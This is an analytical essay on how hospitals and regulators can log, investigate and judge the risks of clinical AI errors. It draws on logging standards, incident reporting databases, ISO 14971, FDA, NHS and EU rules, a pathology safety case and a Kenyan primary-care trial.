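*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for such records, called MedLog. Each model call gets a record with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved passages, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback. The software writes the first part before the model answers, so even a failed call is recorded. Staff or software can add the outcome weeks later.

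The team tried MedLog in four places, and the trial at the University Hospital of Bern shows how investigators can use logs to explain an error without replaying it. A model there estimates intensive care patients' risk of circulatory failure. The log covered 72 patients in the hours before their circulation failed. As the time since their last lactate test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, the model's average risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01. The model had apparently learned to treat a long gap between tests as a sign of low risk, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who worry them less. A clinician would have seen only a reassuring score. The developers had anticipated this effect, but their earlier tests left out moments with missing measurements, when the effect matters most.

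The pilots also show how a log can lack information an investigator needs. In Bern, the records held pointers to the hospital's database instead of copies of the data. This saves space and limits the exposure of private information, but if staff later correct a value, the investigator will see the corrected value unless the database keeps the old one. In a Vietnamese hospital, a model for detecting worsening tetanus created a record only when its estimate passed 50%, so a deterioration it missed would leave no record in the log.

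MedLog treats the field that includes retrieved passages as optional, and suggests that hospitals may save detailed traces for only a sample of calls once a tool is in steady use. If that sample is a random 10%, an incident's detailed trace will be missing nine times out of ten. Hospitals also have to keep records for longer than harm takes to appear. A 30-day limit like the one at Veterans Affairs would erase the evidence for many warfarin bleeds.

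Fuller records increase the risk to privacy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that an organisation had tried to anonymise. A hospital could reduce the risk by restricting access to full records and deleting them after a set period, but an incident discovered after that would be much harder to investigate.

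### What the vendor keeps

A typical hospital has what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call "grey-box" access. It can hold the logs, prompts and retrieved documents, but the vendor holds the model and its training data, which are often the most useful for explaining an incident. An outside regulator may start with only the inputs and outputs.

Even a hospital with perfect records cannot establish some facts about an incident. It cannot prove which model answered, because it has only the name that the vendor's service reported. It cannot see instructions that the vendor adds to each request, or whether the service passed the request to a smaller model. Other requests processed in the same batch can change the answer when the choice between two doses is close. The hospital cannot see those requests, and the vendor cannot recover them unless it recorded them. If the vendor has retired the model, the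 hospital cannot rerun the request on it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need "model version attestation", a timestamped proof that ties an output to the version, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They describe this capability as missing. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not define such a proof.

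*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep a change log for every version and give investigators secure access to the version and runtime environment involved in the incident. In the meantime, a hospital could write both requirements into its vendor contract, along with a minimum period for keeping old versions. Investigators could then replay the case on the right version, although each replay would still be only a sample of its possible outputs.

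### Reviewing cases when the evidence is incomplete

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications without blame to improve practice. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conferences to errors and near misses involving clinical AI. The clinician who notices a problem records the input, the output, the safe answer and any action taken. Investigators add technical details if they can get them. If they can't, they continue the review and list the missing log or unknown version as a weakness for the hospital to correct.

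Reviewers then classify the case along four linked dimensions: the trigger (the condition that exposed the weakness), the mechanism (how the tool or workflow produced the risk), the clinical pathway (the effect on care), and the corrective action (what the hospital will do in response).

In one of the paper's five cases, a 72-year-old patient takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat and has a latest INR of 2.3. The patient has painful, frequent urination but no fever or flank pain, and a urine test suggests an infection. A primary care physician asks the model, Claude Opus 4.7, to help choose an antibiotic. It recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole twice a day for five days and adds that no further medication review is needed. This antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. A safe answer would have included a warning about the interaction, an alternative such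 as nitrofurantoin or fosfomycin where appropriate, and advice to review the warfarin and monitor the INR.

The reviewers classified the case as follows:

- Trigger: the choice of an antibiotic for an older adult on warfarin.
- Mechanism: failure to recognise a drug interaction.
- Clinical pathway: an inappropriate antibiotic recommendation that raises the risk of bleeding.
- Corrective action: a fixed-rule check for interactions between warfarin and antibiotics, suggestions of safer drugs, a prompt to monitor the INR, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk combinations.

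The "mechanism" here mostly restates the error without explaining why the model overlooked a well-known interaction. The paper reports only one output for the case, so the model might make this mistake every time or once in 50 runs. The corrective action is sensible either way, because a fixed rule that compares the two drug names will catch the combination however often the model proposes it. Hospitals can therefore often protect the next patient without knowing the cause, which is more modest than the aim of root cause analysis. Johnston, Adams and Kalra (2026), in *After harm involving AI*, recommend the revised London Protocol, which has a similar outlook and treats an incident as a "window on the system".

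Two clinicians classified all five cases on the four dimensions and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that other reviewers would agree. The raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who presumably understood the categories better than a newcomer would. The entries are free text, and the paper gives only one wording for each, so it is unclear how similar two answers had to be to count as agreement. Even if the 20 classifications were independent, the true agreement rate could be as low as 86%, and if each case counts as one observation, it could be as low as 55%.

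The cases were also easy, since each was a written scenario with a complete prompt, a known output and a clear mistake, and none involved real patients. In a real incident, reviewers may have to decide whether an answer was wrong from a record that has changed since. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework prospectively.

### Reports from many hospitals

An error that looks isolated in one hospital may prove to be part of a pattern when reports from many hospitals are combined. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain device problems to the FDA, which publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Between January 2015 and October 2021, the database received at least 266 reports about devices that used machine learning. The main problem was the data going into the device in 82% of these events and the algorithm's processing in 9%.

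These percentages are weak evidence about AI advice. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and most of the input problems were mechanical, such as scans that stopped midway or parts that moved unexpectedly. Without that machine, the share of input problems falls to roughly 40%. None of the devices was a language model. People are also less likely to report a silent error than a broken scanner.

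Problems with how people used the device made up only 7% of events, but 10 of those 18 harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems. The risk of harm was 4.2 times as high (95% interval 2.5 to 7). In several cases, people having a heart attack checked a home heart monitor, which showed a normal rhythm. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. At least one person delayed seeking help because of the normal result, and the manufacturer blamed the users.

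The reporting rules probably exaggerate the contrast. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could injure someone, even if nobody was hurt, but usually has to report a mistake in using a working device only after an injury. Many harmless mistakes are therefore missing from the database. The finding still supports investigating what people did with an output as carefully as the output itself.

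In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network has collected reports of device problems since 1972. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious risks. ECRI notes that healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools give wrong answers or how often those answers reach patients.

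It also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Voluntary reports will miss many errors if about a third of people in these roles cannot say whether they have seen one.

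ECRI attributes under-reporting in general to reporting systems that are too complicated and to staff's fear of blame (TechTarget, 2026). Errors that do not recur may also go unreported because a clinician who doubts a dose can ask again, get a sensible answer and see no reason to file a report. If an error appears in 1 of 50 runs, the second answer will be free of it 98% of the time. Reports will therefore tend to over-represent errors that a tool repeats.

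Because incident reports rarely come with a count of how often people used the tool, Pan and colleagues recommend using the reports only to sort causes. They illustrate the problem with self-driving cars in California, where companies had to report each time a car left autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had 0.083 events per 1,000 miles and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many.

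A hospital that logs every call to its tool knows how many suggestions the tool made, but it still needs a random audit to estimate how many errors nobody reported. Suppose the anticoagulant tool makes 20,000 suggestions in a year, 40 of them dangerous, and staff report six of those 40. Dividing the six reports by the 20,000 logged suggestions gives a rate of 3 in 10,000, while the true rate is 20 in 10,000.

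## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

An audit can show that an anticoagulant tool makes about 40 dangerous suggestions a year, but not whether 40 is too many. The usual procedure for deciding that comes from ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management.

### Probability, severity and benefit

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Engineers often split the probability in two: P1 is the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the chance that it then leads to harm. In the earlier example with obvious and plausible errors, clinicians approved 23 dangerous doses among 20,000 suggestions, so P1 is 0.00115. If each of those patients has a 3% risk of a serious bleed, the probability of harm per suggestion is

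P1 × P2 = 0.00115 × 0.03 = 0.0000345,

or about 0.7 serious bleeds a year.

The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the manufacturer must choose its own criteria and write them into its plan. If a risk exceeds them, the manufacturer must reduce it, preferably by making the design safer, otherwise by adding protective measures, and only as a last resort through warnings and training. If the risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the medical benefit. It must also judge all the remaining risks together.

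When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, as with many silent errors, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and choose controls based on them. A strict version of this approach assumes that the software will fail with a probability of 1. An unknown probability therefore doesn't automatically rule out a device, but the manufacturer can't treat it as zero.

In 2023, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published TIR34971, a guide to applying the standard to machine learning. It keeps the standard's procedure and adds prompts for finding hazards, such as incomplete or unrepresentative data, bias, users who trust the system too much, and models that continue to learn after release. A team that followed these prompts would probably ask whether the training data included enough kidney patients. The guide does not give an acceptable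 error rate for these patients.

### Who has to analyse hazards

The law generally requires companies that make medical devices to manage risk. In the European Union, this duty comes from the Medical Devices Regulation. In the United States, it comes from the FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated an international standard that requires risk management.

Much American decision support falls outside these rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software Congress excluded from the definition of a device in 2016. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

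- It does not process medical images, or signals from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the revised guidance, issued in January 2026, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". The FDA still considers that a professional may be unable to review the basis for advice on time-critical decisions.

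Covington notes that the guidance does not address AI directly, so it is unclear whether the anticoagulant tool qualifies for the exemption. If the dose comes from a learned model, a clinician can't review how the model reached it, but the tool's maker could argue that the clinician can still check the dose against the INR and a guideline. If the tool did qualify, the device rules would not require its maker to analyse hazards, which fits the finding at Veterans Affairs that no government rule seemed to require such an analysis. The exemption depends on clinicians being able to review the advice, but it doesn't require anyone to show that they catch the errors.

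NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that, in England, DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital that buys the anticoagulant tool must assess the tool's risks itself, even if the manufacturer has already done so.

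Sources differ on how binding these standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, last reviewed in 2023, calls compliance "legally required". The newer review states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers. The current versions date from 2018, and focus groups told NHS England that these versions do not adequately cover AI. A public consultation asked whether the guidance should extend to AI. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* lists its closing date as 11 September 2026.

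The European Union's AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the Act's requirements for AI in products such as medical devices. They now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

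Even the 2028 date may not matter much for medical devices. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would free them from the Act's high-risk requirements. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept that proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing bodies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Manufacturers will still have to manage risk under the device rules, whether or not the proposal is adopted.

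### A safety case for reading prostate biopsies

A manufacturer can't foresee how every hospital will use its product. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) analysed the Paige Prostate Suite, which already had regulatory approval, as three NHS trusts introduced it. The tool uses digital images of biopsy slides to classify each slide as benign or suspicious, mark the most suspicious spot, map the suspicious tissue, and grade any cancer it finds.

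The team first mapped the workflow. A clinician takes several biopsies, and the laboratory slices, stains and scans them. The tool analyses the images, but the pathologist sees its result only after clicking an "AI button". The pathologist then uses many slides to make a diagnosis for the whole patient.

A second map, of hospital computer systems, revealed a risk created by a privacy measure. One hospital did not want the tool to have direct access to patients' identities, so the hospital's software removes them before sending the images and matches the results to patients afterwards. If the matching fails, a pathologist could see a plausible result for the wrong patient. To prevent this, the hospital's IT specialists built a unique link for each patient's results.

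The team looked for hazards by going through the workflow with five prompts: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. They rated each hazard's probability and severity and combined the ratings using a fixed grid.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer missed on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Benign slide flagged as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
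| Marked spot is benign, though the slide has cancer | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Map omits part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Map shows only benign tissue, though the slide has cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

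The team judged all eight risks acceptable without further controls. But the grid loses a lot of information, since it gives a missed cancer the same overall rating as a map that shades too much tissue. The team's scale defines "significant" severity as death or permanent harm but describes a "moderate" risk as one where non-serious injury is possible, so a low probability in effect changes the description of the injury.

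The probability column also departs from ISO 14971, because it describes how often the tool errs rather than how often a patient is harmed. Jia and colleagues chose this partly because they judged clinicians to be highly effective at stopping harm from reaching patients. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that judgment when errors are plausible. The team also rated probability qualitatively because it lacked the operational data to calculate frequencies.

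### Bow-ties and the argument for safety

A bow-tie diagram puts a hazard in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the hazard less likely, and controls on the right limit the damage once it has occurred. If all the controls are on the right, the team should look for ways to prevent the hazard.

Jia and colleagues drew a diagram for the hazard of the tool marking the wrong spot on a slide. The cause is an error by the model, and a possible consequence is that the pathologist overlooks the cancer. This had happened in an earlier study, before the tool had a tissue map. A pathologist correctly identified a slide as cancerous, but changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing that the tool agreed but had marked a benign spot. The map now gives the pathologist a second chance to find the cancer. In one NHS case, the marked spot was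 benign, but the map included the real cancer nearby.

Bow-tie diagrams can make protection look stronger than it is, because each control has its own box even when several could fail together. For example, the map comes from the same model that misplaced the spot, and training and instructions both depend on the same pathologist, who also makes the final decision. A team could reduce this problem by noting beside each control which person, model or data source it depends on.

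The safety case uses the analysis to support its main claim, that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of using the tool in this hospital. The team divided this claim into claims about particular hazards, and those into claims about their causes. For missed cancers, for example, the team has to show that model testing, training, instructions and extra tissue staining control the model's errors, and that the unique link prevents mix-ups between patients.

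The lowest-level claims in a safety argument should rest on evidence, such as test results. In the published version, all five of these claims are marked "to be developed", and the evidence is still to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety teams. The published argument is therefore a useful plan for a safety case, but it does not yet establish that the tool is safe. Two members of the team also worked for Paige at some point, so an independent review of the evidence would be valuable.

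The hospital should reopen the case when it receives a new version of the model, and pathologists need to learn how the model's errors have changed. The hospital should also reopen it after changing how its systems exchange images, because each of the three NHS sites connected the tool differently. The team rated the misplaced spot as negligible from experience so far, and would raise that rating if pathologists searched the rest of the slide less thoroughly. Monitoring can keep the evidence current, but Jia and colleagues leave the design of a full monitoring system to future work. A hospital would do well to set limits in advance, such as the share of planted errors that pathologists may miss before it suspends the tool.

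### The comparison with unaided care

A hospital that doesn't know how often its tool is silently wrong could reasonably refuse to use it until someone finds out. The hospital would be adding a new hazard, so it seems fair to make it show that the hazard is small. A fault in shared software can also affect every clinic on the same day, whereas one doctor's misunderstanding usually affects only that doctor's patients.

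The main objection to refusing a tool because its errors are unmeasured is that the errors of unaided care are also unmeasured and may be more common. Doctors working without the tool also choose wrong doses and forget warnings, often without anyone noticing. On this view, the hospital should compare total harm with the tool and without it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, July 2025) supports this objection. It reports a study of AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool reviews the clinician's notes in the background during a visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician can choose to read, and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

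Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and the researchers compared the two groups over 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians. Independent physicians rated visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 13.9.

These figures also imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits, because avoiding one error in 18.1 visits is a reduction of 5.5 percentage points, or 16% of the original rate. The same calculation gives a treatment error rate of about 55%. With rates this high, refusing to use the tool would also expose patients to errors it could have prevented.

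The evidence on patients' health is weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians judged the written records, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

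The results may not apply to tools that work differently. AI Consult comments on decisions that clinicians have already begun to write down, whereas the anticoagulant tool proposes a dose first, which gives clinicians more opportunity to accept a wrong answer without forming their own opinion.

### What twelve safety reports can establish

The Penda study also had 12 patient safety reports, and none described the tool's advice actively causing harm. This is reassuring about common, obvious harms but provides little evidence about rare or silent ones.

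If 20,000 of the visits were in the AI group and staff would have noticed and reported every harm, finding none would rule out only rates above about 3 in 20,000, or 1 in 6,700. The study's estimates of avoided errors imply that Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so as many as 60 patients a year could still be harmed. But staff don't report everything. If they report 6% of harms, the share cited earlier for adverse events in general, the 20,000 visits provide only as much evidence as 1,200 visits with full reporting. The limit then rises to 1 in 400, or 1,000 patients a year.

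That is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The researchers estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in far more visits at Penda, about 29,000 a year, but many treatment errors do no damage. If the tool did harm 1,000 patients, its benefits would offset that harm only if at least one in 29 of the prevented errors would have been equally harmful. The study can't show whether that is true, because it measured errors much more precisely than injuries.

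The word "actively" also narrows what counts as harm. If a clinician's plan contains a dangerous interaction and the tool shows green, the tool's advice has not actively harmed the patient, but the green light may have discouraged a second look.

Even deliberate reviews can produce different results. Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases from a previous version of the tool and rated no output unsafe in the 99 that had enough information to judge. Agweyu and colleagues reported a 7.8% rate of actively harmful recommendations, also from a GPT-4o tool in Kenyan clinics. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the difference probably comes from something other than chance, such as the tool's version, the choice of cases or the reviewers' standards.

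A comparison with unaided care is fair only if the same reviewers judge both kinds of care without knowing which is which. It also needs a large sample. Suppose reviewers find six dangerous doses among 2,000 anticoagulant doses chosen with the tool, and 12 among 2,000 chosen without it. The tool seems to halve the rate of dangerous doses, but if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. A hospital that defends a tool on the basis of net harm therefore has to measure errors both with the tool and without it.

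### New harms to particular patients

Even if the tool clearly reduces total harm, a moral problem remains, because it may harm patients who would have been safe under unaided care. Suppose that, without the anticoagulant tool, 60 of 20,000 dose decisions a year would be dangerous. With the tool, 30 are dangerous, including 10 that would have been dangerous anyway. The tool has protected 50 patients and endangered 20 who would otherwise have been safe.

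Medicine often accepts such exchanges. Warfarin prevents strokes in some patients and causes bleeds in others. One justification is that nobody knows in advance which patients will be harmed. If every patient's risk falls from 0.3% to 0.15%, each has a reason to prefer the tool, including those it later harms.

That justification fails if the hospital can identify who bears the new risk. Suppose the figures divide like this:

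| Patients | Dose decisions | Dangerous without the tool | Dangerous with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 1,000 | 5 | 25 |
| All others | 19,000 | 55 | 5 |
| Total | 20,000 | 60 | 30 |

The total has halved, but the risk for kidney patients has risen fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%. They would have no reason to accept the tool for their own sake. The hospital would do better to exclude kidney patients than to use the tool for everyone or reject it, because the total would then fall to 10 with no increase in risk for either group.

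Excluding a group isn't always this easy. The hospital may not know which patients are at higher risk, or those patients' usual care may be so poor that they benefit from the tool despite its errors. It could then use the tool with extra safeguards, such as earlier blood tests, while it looks for the cause. But the hospital should still look for such groups, even if the tool's average results are good. An unmeasured error rate is most worrying when a known group may bear most of the risk. There is then a strong case for withholding the tool from that group until the hospital has measured the error rate there, even if other patients continue to benefit.
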